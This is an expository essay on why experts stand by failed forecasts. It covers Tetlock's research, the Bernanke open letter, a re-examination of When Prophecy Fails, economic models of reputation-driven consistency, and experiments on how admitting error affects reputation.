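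Experts who say "I was almost right" after a failed forecast rarely say "I was almost wrong" after a successful one. This is a problem even if each of their claims about a particular event is defensible. If small accidents often decide what happens, they must also have decided some of the cases in which a forecast came true, so these experts should say they were almost wrong after some of their successes.

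Tetlock also checked whether the hedgehogs' excuses, if true, could explain their poorer accuracy. He gave forecasters partial credit for outcomes that they said had nearly happened. This helped hedgehogs more than foxes, since hedgehogs had more misses to excuse, but they matched the foxes' accuracy only when the credit was implausibly generous. Hedgehogs were also unwilling to let their rivals use the same defence. Allowing for disputes about whether an event had confirmed or refuted a forecast did not help the hedgehogs catch up either, because both groups raised such disputes about equally often.

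Non-experts also use near misses selectively. *When are leaders blamed for bad events that never happened?* (2025) describes two experiments in which 1,927 Americans judged how much blame Presidents Trump and Biden deserved for disasters that had not occurred, such as a nuclear attack. Participants blamed a president more when told the disaster had nearly happened, and this effect was larger among the president's opponents. The participants had no forecasts of their own to protect, so loyalty to a side may be enough to produce the double standard.

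Having to answer for a decision seems to make excuses more common. Markman and Tetlock (2000), in *‘I couldn’t have known’*, asked people to make a stock investment whose result depended on something nobody could have foreseen. Participants whom the researchers made accountable for the decision were especially likely to say that they could not have known, and so to deny responsibility. The excuse was just as true for everyone else, so its truth cannot explain why accountable people used it more. But they may not have believed it any more strongly, since people who don't expect to be questioned have little reason to mention an excuse even if they have one.

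In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock followed experts' reactions as events confirmed or refuted their forecasts, and found that those who had been wrong used the defences to stay confident in their original views. Their confidence could also lead them to use the defences, since experts who have already decided to keep a theory will look for reasons to keep it.

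### The open letter to Ben Bernanke

In November 2010 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was about to buy $600 billion of government bonds with newly created money, a policy known as quantitative easing. It hoped to lower long-term interest rates and raise employment. In *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke*, about two dozen economists, investors and writers, including Asness and Boskin, asked the bank's chairman to stop. They argued that the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation" and would not promote employment, and they worried that the purchases would distort financial markets. They did not give a probability or a date for these predictions.

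By October 2014 inflation was still low, and unemployment had fallen from 9.8% to 6.1%. Nine of the signatories commented to Bloomberg News, and all nine stood by the letter. Richard Bove, a bank analyst, said most of the new money had never reached the economy, in effect arguing that the conditions for inflation had not been met. The author Amity Shlaes said inflation could still come. James Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates, said there was plenty of inflation on Wall Street, though not necessarily at the checkout counter. Grant's reply does not fit neatly into Tetlock's list, because he disputed that the prediction had failed.

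Some of the signatories had a reasonable case on the other parts of the letter. John Taylor, an economist at Stanford University, pointed to the slow recovery and said he saw no evidence that the policy had worked. Falling unemployment does not refute him, because unemployment might have fallen as fast without the bond purchases. But Taylor also said that everything the letter mentioned had happened, including the risk of inflation.

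The historian Niall Ferguson defended the open letter to Bernanke by pointing to its use of the word "risk" and its lack of a date. Uneasy Money's *Just How Infamous Was that Infamous Open Letter to Bernanke?* (2014) lists this appeal to risk as one of two arguments that signatories were making. The strength of this argument depends on how large a risk they had in mind. Suppose serious inflation within four years had a 5% chance without the Federal Reserve's asset purchases, and the signatories believed that the purchases raised it to 25%. Four years without serious inflation then had a probability of 75% if they were right and 95% if the purchases made no difference, a likelihood ratio of 0.79. Someone who had been 80% sure of the signatories' claim should drop only to 76%, so standing by the letter would be close to correct. If the signatories had meant a 70% chance, the ratio would be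 0.32, and the same person's confidence should have fallen to 56%.

Because the letter contained no number, a signatory could claim in 2014 to have meant a smaller risk, even if many readers had understood a larger one in 2010. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Bloomberg News, "The clever thing forecasters do is never give a number and a date." He then predicted that core inflation, which leaves out food and energy prices, would go above 2%, and added that he didn't know when. American inflation rose sharply in 2021 and 2022, after a pandemic and much larger bond purchases. A signatory could count that as vindication, because the letter set no deadline for its prediction.

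The fund manager Cliff Asness, who had declined to comment to Bloomberg News, defended himself in *The Inflation Imputation* (RealClearMarkets, 2014). He complained that the reporters had clearly wanted "a blanket admission of error" but got none from the replies. Most of the other signatories, however, had not replied. Some may have changed their minds in private, which would have given them a good reason not to return a reporter's call.

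### A failed prophecy

Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs typically belong to political or theoretical movements, whose members help them find excuses for failed predictions. The most famous study of a group whose prediction failed is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They argued that such a failure can make committed believers more active than before.

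Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials were sending her messages, including a warning that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and a promise that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe. The saucers did not come. Early on the 21st, Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity now telephoned newspapers to spread the news, and the most committed of them kept their faith.

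Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance. People feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done, and they try to reduce it. A follower who has given up a job for a prophecy can't undo the sacrifice. Admitting that the prophecy was false would mean accepting that the sacrifice was pointless, so explaining away the failure is more comfortable. Winning converts also reduces the discomfort, because a belief seems more likely to be true when other people share it.

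Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with the researchers' notes, which had been sealed among Festinger's papers, and found that its main claims were false. The group had recruited energetically before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's leading followers, had published the prophecy in a magazine in September and October 1954, and the group had planned a book of her teachings. The notes also describe members working hard to convert five visiting teenagers before the predicted date. If the followers were already recruiting, the fact that they approached newspapers afterwards is much weaker evidence that the failure made them recruit. They may have wanted to give their side of the story to a press that was mocking them.

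The researchers had also interfered. The group treated Riecken, one of the researchers, as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out of the house. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead answered that he had given up almost everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and said his doubts were gone, and Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Laughead's answer is a vivid statement of attachment, but he gave it to comfort a man who was pretending to have doubts, so it is poor evidence of what he would have said or believed if left alone.

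According to Kelly, the belief did not last. Martin told a flying-saucer magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. The group broke up. Martin taught new followers for decades, but she never defended the prophecy or the message that replaced it in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian formally recanted, but they too stopped promoting the prophecy. They kept writing and speaking about aliens.

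Parts of Kelly's argument can be answered. Festinger and his co-authors had blamed the break-up on outside pressure, since Martin fled the area under threat of being committed to a mental hospital and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children. A group can scatter for such reasons while its members still believe. Kelly's evidence about what they believed is also weaker than the evidence about what they did. Not mentioning a prophecy for decades could be a sign of either embarrassment or disbelief. Martin's remark to the magazine is an odd recantation, because she said she had never expected the thing she had predicted instead of admitting she had been wrong. Her claim resembles the misremembered forecasts of Tetlock's experts.

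Martin and the Laugheads also continued to believe in messages from space. Kelly answers that this should not count as persistence by the book's own standard. *When Prophecy Fails* discusses the Millerites, Christians who had expected Christ to return in 1844, and treats the failed date as evidence against the sect's prediction, not against Christianity. By the same standard, the test in 1954 was whether people went on believing in Martin's flood and its cancellation. Kelly seems right about this, and the book then shows only a few days' persistence, during which the researchers were encouraging the believers.

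### Whether refutation strengthens belief

Kelly reviews several studies of other failed prophecies, which give little support to the idea that believers respond by recruiting. Hardyck and Braden (1962) followed a Pentecostal group whose predicted catastrophe did not happen and saw no burst of proselytising. Balch and colleagues (1983) found that a Baha'i group became smaller and less enthusiastic after a similar failure. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, who have predicted the end of the world more than once, found that recruitment suffered after failed dates.

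Whether such groups usually survive is more contested. Two influential reviews, by Melton (1985) and Dawson (1999), concluded that many do. Kelly argues that these reviews suffer from survivorship bias, because scholars can more easily find groups that still exist. Kelly also found that, of the five groups Melton offered as survivors, two had fallen apart at once, one had lost many members, and the fate of another could not be verified. Still, the Jehovah's Witnesses clearly outlived their failed predictions. A movement can survive because members value its community and its other teachings, even if it loses some confidence and some recruits with each failure.

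Psychologists have tested cognitive dissonance in many laboratory experiments, so the theory does not depend on Martin's group alone. A common design asks people to write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that people will shift their opinion towards the essay more if they feel they chose to write it, because those without a choice can blame the experimenter and so have less discomfort to resolve. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), led by David Vaidis, tested this prediction with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Opinions did not differ significantly between participants who were free to refuse and those who were not.

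Participants who argued against their own view ended up closer to the essay's position than those who wrote about something neutral. Arguing for a claim can therefore shift a person's opinion towards it. But the effect did not depend on free choice, even though the theory says it should. People may simply persuade themselves by thinking of arguments, much as defensive bolstering leads them to rehearse one side. This result weakens the best-known explanation of why refutation might strengthen belief, but the experiment did not test whether refutation has that effect, because it involved no failed predictions.

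Better evidence that failure sometimes raises confidence comes from Tetlock's experts, since some hedgehogs became more confident in their views after their forecasts had failed. The average hedgehog lost confidence, but only 19% as much as the expert's own numbers required. When the average revision is that small and answers vary a good deal, some people will move in the wrong direction by chance. Stated confidence can easily shift by a few points between interviews years apart, and an expert may have met real evidence for the theory in the meantime. To show that failure itself raised their confidence, a researcher would need to compare these hedgehogs with similar experts whose forecasts had not yet come due.

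## When a reputation-minded expert gains by refusing to change

Tetlock's hedgehogs seem to have believed their own excuses. But an expert can also update perfectly in private and still repeat an old forecast in public, because changing it might make clients doubt the expert's ability. Economists have studied this incentive with mathematical models in which experts have no bias and no favourite theory. These experts know exactly how doubtful their forecast has become, and stand by it only when doing so makes them look more able.

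### Bold at first, rigid later

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who invests in a project over several periods. In each period the manager privately receives a rough estimate of the project's profitability and then decides how much to invest. Able managers receive more precise estimates. Other people see only the investments, so they use them to judge the manager's ability. The manager cares about this judgement as well as profits.

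Managers in this model start by exaggerating, investing as if their estimates were more reliable than they are. Later they respond too little to new information. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018), a survey of such models, attributes the reversal to how far an able manager should move at each stage. Able managers can trust their first estimate, so they move far from what everyone expected. After a few periods they should already be close to the right answer, so a large change suggests that their earlier investments were mistakes.

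A large change of opinion can be a sign of ability the first time and of mediocrity the second. In an invented example, the true profitability of projects varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates have a typical error of 0.5 for able managers and 2 for mediocre ones. Under Bayes' rule, the first estimate typically moves an able manager's opinion by 0.89 and a mediocre manager's by 0.45. The second estimate moves them by 0.30 and 0.37, and the third by 0.18 and 0.31. An economist who wanted to appear able would therefore publish a striking first recession forecast and then barely adjust it.

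Prendergast and Stole relate their result to psychological research on cognitive dissonance. Their managers act like people who can't bear to admit a mistake, although the model doesn't include any discomfort from admitting one. In *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, Halac and Kremer apply similar reasoning to a manager who privately learns that a project is failing. The manager may delay quitting because admitting the failure would hurt their reputation.

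### Two reports from one expert

In the model of Prendergast and Stole, admitting that an earlier choice was bad always hurts. Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, found conditions under which it can help. In Li's model, a client hires a consultant to say whether a project is good or bad, which are equally likely at the start. The consultant receives early evidence and reports what it suggests, then receives better evidence and reports again. The client decides whether to invest, and afterwards everyone learns whether the project was good. Consultants are either able or mediocre, and only they know which. Their next wage depends on how likely the client thinks they are to be able rather than mediocre, given the two reports and the project's true quality.

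Suppose half of all experts are able. Their first piece of evidence is right 80% of the time and their second 90%. For mediocre experts the figures are 50% and 55%, so their early evidence is no better than a coin toss. Observers assume that everyone reports honestly, and use Bayes' rule to judge ability once they know the outcome:

| First report | Second report | How often able experts do this | How often mediocre experts do this | Probability of being judged able |
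|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| Wrong | Right | 18% | 27.5% | 0.40 |
| Right | Wrong | 8% | 22.5% | 0.26 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 22.5% | 0.08 |

Suppose a mediocre expert has forecast a recession and the second piece of evidence points the other way. The expert believes the new evidence has a 55% chance of being right. Standing firm gives a 45% chance of looking right twice, worth 0.72, and a 55% chance of looking wrong twice, worth 0.08, for an average of 0.37. Revising gives a 55% chance of looking wrong and then right, worth 0.40, and a 45% chance of looking right and then wrong, worth 0.26. That averages 0.34, so the expert gains by repeating a forecast that is probably wrong.

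An able expert in the same position should revise. When their two pieces of evidence conflict, the second is right 69% of the time, so an able expert who stands firm will probably be wrong twice. They expect 0.28 from standing firm and 0.35 from revising.

These figures show the incentive but are not a full equilibrium, because the observers assume that experts report honestly, and mediocre experts have reason not to. Observers who understood the incentive would give less credit for two matching reports and more for a revision. Standing firm would then be less attractive, and at some point mediocre experts would do equally well by standing firm or revising. If pay rises in proportion to perceived ability, this happens when they repeat their first report in about 10% of conflicts, so the distortion in this example is fairly modest.

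The distortion can be much larger. In one of Li's examples, only one expert in a thousand is able. Able experts are right 95% of the time at first and always right the second time. Mediocre experts are right only half the time at first, then receive evidence that is right 90% of the time. When that evidence contradicts their first report, they still repeat the report half the time, which cuts the accuracy of their final reports from 90% to 70%. They do this because a change would suggest that they were wrong at first, which an able expert rarely is. They have almost no chance of being judged able whatever they do, but their pay depends entirely on that chance.

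Able experts revise in these examples because they have more reason than mediocre experts to trust their later evidence over their earlier evidence, which Li describes as improving faster. The incentive can reverse if able experts are right about 90% of the time on both occasions, while mediocre experts improve from 50% to 60%. If the two pieces of evidence conflict, an able expert is then nearly undecided, but a mediocre expert has some reason to believe the second. The able expert is therefore more tempted to repeat the first report, and the mediocre expert has to do the same to avoid standing out. Li shows that if the able experts' early evidence is good enough, everybody repeats their first report and the second report adds no information.

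### When a change of mind is a good sign

A client often has to judge an expert before the outcome is known. In the worked example, when experts report honestly, able experts give two matching reports 74% of the time and mediocre experts 50%. A client who sees a revision should therefore lower the probability that the expert is able from 50% to 34%. But if mediocre experts pretend to be consistent, a larger share of the remaining revisions comes from able experts. Once mediocre experts stand firm in more than 48% of conflicts, a revision raises the probability that the expert is able.

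Mediocre experts will refuse to change their reports if most of the rewards go to experts with the very best reputations. Li derives such rewards from the client's decisions, since a client who acts only on very reliable advice gains nothing from an expert who is probably mediocre. Suppose experts in the worked example earn nothing until the client thinks there is a 45% chance that they are able, and their pay rises steadily from there. Mediocre experts then stand firm in about 57% of conflicts. A client who sees a revision should put the chance that the expert is able at 55%, compared with 49% after two matching reports.

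Mediocre experts still refuse to revise, even when everyone knows that revising looks better, because the largest reward goes to those who are right twice, and revising gives up that chance. Standing firm is a gamble, made attractive by how much larger that reward is than the others. Able experts revise because they know they would probably lose the gamble.

Li suggests that changes of mind may be valued in forecasts of financial crises and decisions about wars, where mistakes do great harm, and that consistency may be valued in routine work such as forecasting demand for an existing product. These are conjectures from the model, and it would take experiments to find out how people react to someone who changes their mind. The result also depends on experts knowing how able they are. If they don't, able and mediocre experts face almost the same choice when their evidence conflicts, and Li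 shows that consistency is then always the better sign of ability. Young forecasters who have had little feedback may well not know how able they are.

When forecasters report honestly in the model's worked example, the final report is right 80% of the time if the two reports match and 60% of the time after a revision. In field studies of revisions, forecasters who changed their minds would therefore make more mistakes than those who didn't, even if nobody were protecting a reputation.

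### Asking only for a final report

If early reports tempt experts to be consistent, a client could ask for one report after all the evidence is in. Li finds that experts then honestly report what their second piece of evidence suggests, because they have no earlier statement to defend. But the client never learns about the first piece of evidence, and so has less information about how confident to be.

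In the worked example, a single final report is right 72.5% of the time. If the client gets two reports and mediocre experts stand firm in 10% of conflicts, the client can be 79% sure after matching reports and 60% sure after a revision. A client who needs to be 75% sure before investing couldn't act on the single report, but could act on two that match. Li concludes that clients who need great precision may do better with two reports even if experts distort the second. A single report is better when able experts are extremely rare, or when mediocre experts improve so much faster than able ones that the second of two reports would be worthless.

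Asking for both reports at the end does not solve the problem. When able experts improve faster, both kinds of expert would give their final opinion twice, which makes them look both consistent and accurate. The first report is informative only because the expert has to make it before seeing the later evidence. A newspaper that wants to know how an economist's view has changed therefore needs to have the old forecast on file and cannot rely on asking the economist afterwards.

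### Consistency as a sign of skill

In *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), Falk and Zimmermann tested whether people infer ability from consistency, and whether others anticipate this. The version of the experiment they described in 2011 had 168 participants. Some of them estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in two texts, each shown for 60 seconds. They knew that the number was the same in both texts (it was 233). They earned up to €5 for each estimate, depending on its accuracy.

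In one group, 64 people made two estimates and competed in pairs to be hired for a third task. An employer saw only the difference between each person's two estimates and hired one of the pair. The person hired received €10, and the employer's pay depended on that person's accuracy in the third task. Of the 32 employers, 75% hired the more consistent estimator. The 72 people in the other group made the same two estimates without an employer.

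Estimators who hoped for the €10 gave first and second answers that differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in the group without an employer. People in the second group knew the correct number had not changed and still moved a long way from the answer they had written down, so any private wish to be consistent must have been fairly weak. Since both groups had written down their answers, the smaller gap in the competing group must have come from the chance of being hired.

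Employers were right that consistency can indicate skill. When no employer was involved, people whose two answers were closer together also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.43). But this relationship almost disappeared among people competing to be hired. Once consistency earned a reward, poor estimators could give consistent answers as easily as good ones.

The experiment supports the basic idea behind these models, but it left out a part that matters to forecasters. The employers chose before learning whether the estimates were any good, so being wrong twice carried no extra penalty with them. In the formal model that accompanies the 2011 experiment, observers likewise never check the answer. A person who has doubts compares the reputation gained by repeating an answer with the reduced chance of being right. Standing firm pays if

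α × β ≥ 1 − 2*l*

where α is the share of people who are highly able, β is how much a reputation for ability matters compared with being right, and *l* is the remaining probability that the first answer is correct. A mediocre expert who is 45% sure of the first answer, in a population that is half able, would stand firm if reputation mattered at least a fifth as much as being right. With only 20% confidence in the first answer, reputation would have to matter 1.2 times as much. So even without anybody checking, strong contrary evidence makes a public change of mind more likely.

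### Hearing only from colleagues who agree

An organisation that wants both an early forecast and an honest revision might try to change what forecasters know when they revise. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2026), by Georgy Lukyanov, extends Li's model to two experts who each report twice. Before the second report, a platform can show one expert the other's first forecast. The eventual decision-maker sees everything, whether or not the platform shares that forecast.

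A colleague's agreement can do harm by making a weaker forecaster more confident that their first forecast will turn out right, and so more willing to ignore new evidence against it. Hiding every forecast avoids this, but weaker forecasters are still tempted to stand firm. Under certain conditions, the most accurate policy is to reveal some agreements and no disagreements. Forecasters know the policy, so when they hear nothing, they have to consider that the colleague may have disagreed. Their first forecast then seems less likely to be right, and a weaker forecaster with contrary evidence becomes willing to revise it.

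In Lukyanov's example, 40% of experts are able. Able experts' evidence is right 82.5% of the time at first and 95% later, while weaker experts' evidence improves from 55% to 62.5%. The best policy reveals about 71% of agreements. When an expert hears nothing, the odds on their original answer are multiplied by 0.7, which is just enough to make weaker experts revise whenever their new evidence conflicts with it. Revealing more agreements would only encourage the experts who heard about them to keep their original answers.

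The policy's benefit is small, at about three more correct decisions per thousand than showing forecasters everything and nearly fourteen more than showing them nothing. It could be worthwhile for an organisation that handles thousands of similar questions, if it costs little to run. But the ranking can change when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. For example, if missing a real event is nine times as bad as a false alarm, showing forecasters nothing does better than this policy. The model also has an equilibrium in which experts ignore all their evidence because nobody expects their reports to be informative, and no feedback policy helps in that case.

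With two colleagues, the platform could use a simpler rule and tell the forecaster only when both agree. Silence then means that at least one disagreed, so the platform does not need to hide agreements at random. All these policies require forecasters to draw subtle conclusions from silence, and Lukyanov did not test whether people do.

### Choosing when to predict

Experts can also protect their reputation by not making a prediction. In *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, Smirnov and Starkov (2026) modelled analysts who may make at most one prediction about a coming event, at a time of their choice. Real experts may learn the answer as the event approaches, and they report it when they do. Quacks never learn anything but want to pass as experts. In this model, earlier predictions are more trustworthy. Yet any prediction lowers the analyst's reputation until the outcome is known,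 while silent analysts' reputations gradually improve.

Experts would wait if a late correct prediction earned as much credit as an early one, so early correct predictions must earn more. Quacks would then all rush to guess early, except that doing so temporarily lowers their reputation compared with staying silent.

Suppose half of analysts are experts, experts have an even chance of learning the answer in each of two periods, and an analyst's pay rises with the square of the odds that the analyst is an expert. Making a prediction in the first period lowers the probability that an analyst is an expert from 50% to 49%, while staying silent in that period raises it to 51%. The probability rises to 66% if an early prediction turns out to be correct, and to 64% if a late one does. A wrong prediction reduces it to zero, because experts in this model never guess. An analyst who stays silent in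 both periods ends at 56%.

In the model, quacks spread their predictions over time only if a top reputation brings disproportionately large rewards, as it may for star analysts. Otherwise, any predictions all come at a single date. Nobody in the model revises a forecast, so it does not explain why people defend old ones. But it suggests that publishing a forecast can hurt a forecaster's reputation even before any evidence against the forecast arrives.

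### Reputation in the laboratory

Economists can rarely see what evidence a real forecaster had, so they have tested some of these ideas in laboratories. In *Career Concerns Incentives*, Koch et al. (2009) tested a related theory, in which people work harder to make their abilities look better, and found evidence that such incentives affect behaviour.

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2018), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested reputational forecasting more directly, using balls with a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core. A computer drew each ball from one of two urns. The shell always matched the core in the informative urn, but the two colours were unrelated in the other. A participant playing the forecaster saw the shell and reported its colour. An evaluator then saw the report and the core, and estimated the chance that the ball had come from the informative urn. The forecaster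 earned more when this estimate was higher.

When 8 of the 10 balls in each urn had a blue core, a forecaster who saw an orange shell had a reason to report a blue core. The core was still 57% likely to be blue, and a report that matched the core made the forecaster look well informed. If the evaluator expected honesty, their estimate of the chance that the forecaster was well informed averaged 38% after a lie and 29% after an honest report. With only 6 blue cores, the averages were 22% for lying and 44% for honesty. As predicted, participants were more likely to report orange honestly when there were fewer blue cores, and when they faced computerised evaluators programmed to trust them.

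However, around a third of reports were honest even when lying would have gained the forecaster more, including among people who had played many rounds. Human evaluators also gave too much credit for accuracy. With 8 blue cores, theory predicts that forecasters will always say blue, so a blue report should leave the evaluator's estimate at 50% whether or not it matches the core. The evaluators' actual estimates were 56% after a match and 30% after a mismatch. A forecaster who hid an orange shell could expect an estimate of about 45% instead of 50%, so lying gained less than the theory predicts.

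Each of these forecasters made only one report, so the experiment does not test whether people refuse to revise. It does support the general claim that people shade forecasts to look competent, since the forecasters lied to agree with what was already likely. The results also suggest that the models overstate the problem, because some people prefer to be honest and audiences punish errors more than a perfectly rational observer would. But harsher punishment may not encourage revision if audiences also punish forecasters for having been wrong the first time.

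Most of these models let the expert say only which of two outcomes is more likely. Letting experts give exact probabilities may not help much. Valsecchi describes a result by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen that an expert who cares only about reputation can at best convey the direction of the evidence, not its strength. In such a model, clients could not assume that a 70% recession forecast reflects stronger evidence than a 60% one.

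That result, like Li's, assumes that experts receive no direct reward for accuracy. Real forecasters often do, such as when they invest their own money or compete for prizes. In the worked example, the mediocre expert who refuses to revise gains 0.035 in perceived ability but lowers the chance of a correct final forecast from 55% to 45%. If observers assume honesty, the expert would do better to revise as long as being right is worth more than about a third as much as changing the client's opinion of the expert from certainly mediocre to certainly able.

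## What admitting error costs, and what people expect it to cost

An expert who is tempted to stand by a prediction has to guess what the audience thinks of people who change their minds. In the models of reputation, the audience's opinion follows from assumptions about how able and mediocre experts behave. Psychologists have instead asked audiences what they think, and asked people who were wrong what they expect an audience to think. If people overestimate the damage to their reputation, better information could remove some of their reluctance to revise in public.

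### Backing down in front of investors

John, Jeong and colleagues (2019), in *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one’s stance in spite of the evidence*, studied 84 entrepreneurs who pitched their start-ups to a panel of investors in the United States. After each pitch, the investors asked questions for two minutes and sometimes raised facts that contradicted what the entrepreneur had said. Coders judged from the transcripts that 20 entrepreneurs changed their position in response. The odds of reaching the final were 5.87 times as high for these 20 as for the other 64.

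The paper describes those who backed down as 5.87 times more likely to advance, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in probability. Only one split of the 22 finalists fits the published figures. Eleven of the 20 who backed down reached the final (55%), as did 11 of the 64 who did not (17%), so those who backed down were about three times as likely to reach it. The odds ratio is also very imprecise because the sample is so small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 18.

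The entrepreneurs also weren't randomly assigned to back down. Investors contradicted only some of the pitches, so some of the 64 may never have had anything to back down from. Investors may also argue more with entrepreneurs whose ideas interest them. In one of the coding examples, an investor told an entrepreneur selling insoles that the design was really for making shoes, and the entrepreneur agreed that the company could make both. The investor may simply have liked having the suggestion accepted.

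An experiment by John and colleagues avoided most of these problems. They asked 311 people online to act as investors and read about an entrepreneur who had left labour costs out of a profit forecast, making it 5% too high. Half read that he corrected the forecast, and half that he insisted it was right. Support for letting him advance averaged 4.95 on a 7-point scale when he corrected it and 3.45 when he did not. Participants thought he was more confident when he insisted he was right (5.65 against 4.50), but less intelligent (3.97 against 5.13). Two summary sentences in the paper mistakenly reverse this, but its abstract and data match the results given here.

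The researchers estimated that looking more intelligent raised support for the entrepreneur by 0.87 points, while looking less confident lowered it by 0.20. But the error was small and nobody could dispute it, and correcting it left the business plan intact. An economist who has given a 90% chance of recession would have to retract a much larger claim.

How much people value intelligence over confidence also depends on the job. John and colleagues described two debaters to 186 people. One debater had changed position when a moderator produced contrary facts. When asked whom they would hire as an engineer, 73% chose that debater, but only 49% chose the same debater as a motivational speaker. In a similar study, changing position helped would-be judges more than would-be politicians.

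### What people expected observers to think

John and colleagues also tested whether people foresee these reactions. They asked 198 other people whether they thought money or culture mattered more to an indigenous community in Chile that had refused a power company's offers for its land. Participants then read an interview that contradicted their answer. Some imagined changing their minds, others imagined sticking to their answer, and all predicted how a stranger would rate them.

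People expected a change of mind to make them look 0.65 points more intelligent and 1.10 points less confident. Observers who rated someone in the same situation saw a change of mind as a sign of more intelligence, by 1.36 points, and less confidence, by 0.93 points. The predictions were right about the direction of both effects, and John and colleagues call them generally accurate, but people expected only about half the gain in perceived intelligence and slightly overestimated the loss in perceived confidence.

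In the last experiment, 816 people faced the same interview contradicting their answer and decided whether to change it. They were told that other participants would rate them, and their bonus depended on either how confident they seemed or how good their judgement seemed. Which of the two determined the bonus made no clear difference to whether they backed down. 56.3% backed down when one person was going to see their decision, and 50.6% did when 20 people were. John and colleagues conclude that people care more about saving face than about making the impression that would pay best.

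The evidence for that conclusion is weak. If audience size had no effect, a gap this large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. The paper reports a significant effect, but the regression coefficients show an effect in only one of the two bonus groups. The experiment also compared an audience of one stranger with a larger audience, so it didn't test real privacy.

### Who collected the data

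One of the paper's four authors is Francesca Gino, whom Harvard investigators found to have committed research misconduct in work for other papers. Bazerman, Minson and colleagues report in *About 'Many Co-Authors'* that Harvard put Gino on leave in June 2023 and asked for four articles to be retracted over concerns about data tampering. Gino has denied wrongdoing and sued Harvard. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) set out evidence of fraud in four papers in a series of posts. In one of them, *Data Falsificada (Part 2)*, they wrote that as far as they knew, none of Gino's co-authors had helped collect the data for the studies in question. It therefore matters who collected this paper's data on backing down.

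Bazerman and five other co-authors of Gino asked everyone who had published with Gino whether Gino had been involved in collecting the data for each study. All three co-authors of the paper on backing down replied. Many Co-Authors, the website that publishes the answers, lists three studies for the paper, which reports five, and does not attribute the data collection for any of the three to Gino. It does not name who did collect the data, and its organisers have not vetted the answers. The replies offer some reassurance, but the paper's result would be more trustworthy if an unconnected team replicated it.

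### Facts and opinions

An older experiment found the opposite. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1974) had people watch someone try to change another person's mind on a matter of taste. The onlookers thought that people who resisted were more intelligent than people who gave in. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) point out that those who gave in did so without resisting, and that the persuaders thought better of them for it.

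John and colleagues suspected that onlookers respect a change of mind about facts but not about opinions. They asked 645 people to judge someone who had said whether capital punishment deters crime. In the factual version, the person had answered based on the available evidence, then learned of a study of murder rates that contradicted the answer. Observers rated the person's judgement at 3.81 if the person kept the original answer and 4.72 if the person changed it. In the opinion version, the person had given a personal opinion, then learned that one other participant disagreed. Here the ratings were 4.60 for keeping the answer and 3.74 for changing it. In both versions, changing the answer made the person look much less confident.

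The two versions also differed in the strength of the evidence. A comparison of murder rates across states gives at least some evidence about deterrence, while one anonymous stranger's vote is almost no evidence at all. Observers may have marked people down for changing their minds without a good reason, whatever the subject. If so, an economist who revises a recession forecast can limit the damage by showing the figures that prompted the revision. That will be harder when the audience disputes what the figures mean.

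### Scientists whose findings fail

When another laboratory repeats a study and does not get the same result, the original scientists face a factual question in front of an expert audience. Fetterman and Sassenberg asked 281 published scientists, most of them psychologists, to imagine such a failure. About half imagined that the failed replication was of a finding of their own that they were proud of, and predicted how other scientists would react. The rest imagined that it was of someone else's prominent finding, and said how they themselves would react. In some versions the original scientist wrote online that "it looks like I was wrong about the effect", and in others the scientist wrote that the effect still seemed real.

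Scientists rated damage to reputation on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more damage. Those rating their own reputation averaged 2.87, while those rating someone else's averaged 2.24. Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists exaggerate the harm. Scientists may instead underestimate how harshly they judge others, since the first group predicted what other scientists would think and the second described what they themselves would think. Many participants also came through Twitter, where supporters of replication may have been over-represented.

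Scientists who judged someone else rated the damage at 2.09 on average if that person admitted being wrong and 2.38 if not. The difference came mainly from their opinions of the original study, including suspicions about its methods. Scientists who imagined their own failure expected an admission to make almost no difference overall (2.85 against 2.90). They seem to have feared the failed replication more than the admission, and the replication has already failed by the time they decide what to say.

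No group in that experiment judged a scientist whose finding had held up, so it can't show how much the failure itself hurts a scientist's reputation. In *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) set such a baseline by asking 4,786 American adults to rate the ability and ethics of "Researcher X", who had published an interesting result. The participants then rated X again after various later events. The table gives some of the changes in their ratings, in standard deviations.

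| What happened after X published | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher repeated the study and got the same result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X could not repeat the result and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X could not repeat the result and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other questions without checking the result | −0.50 | −0.40 |

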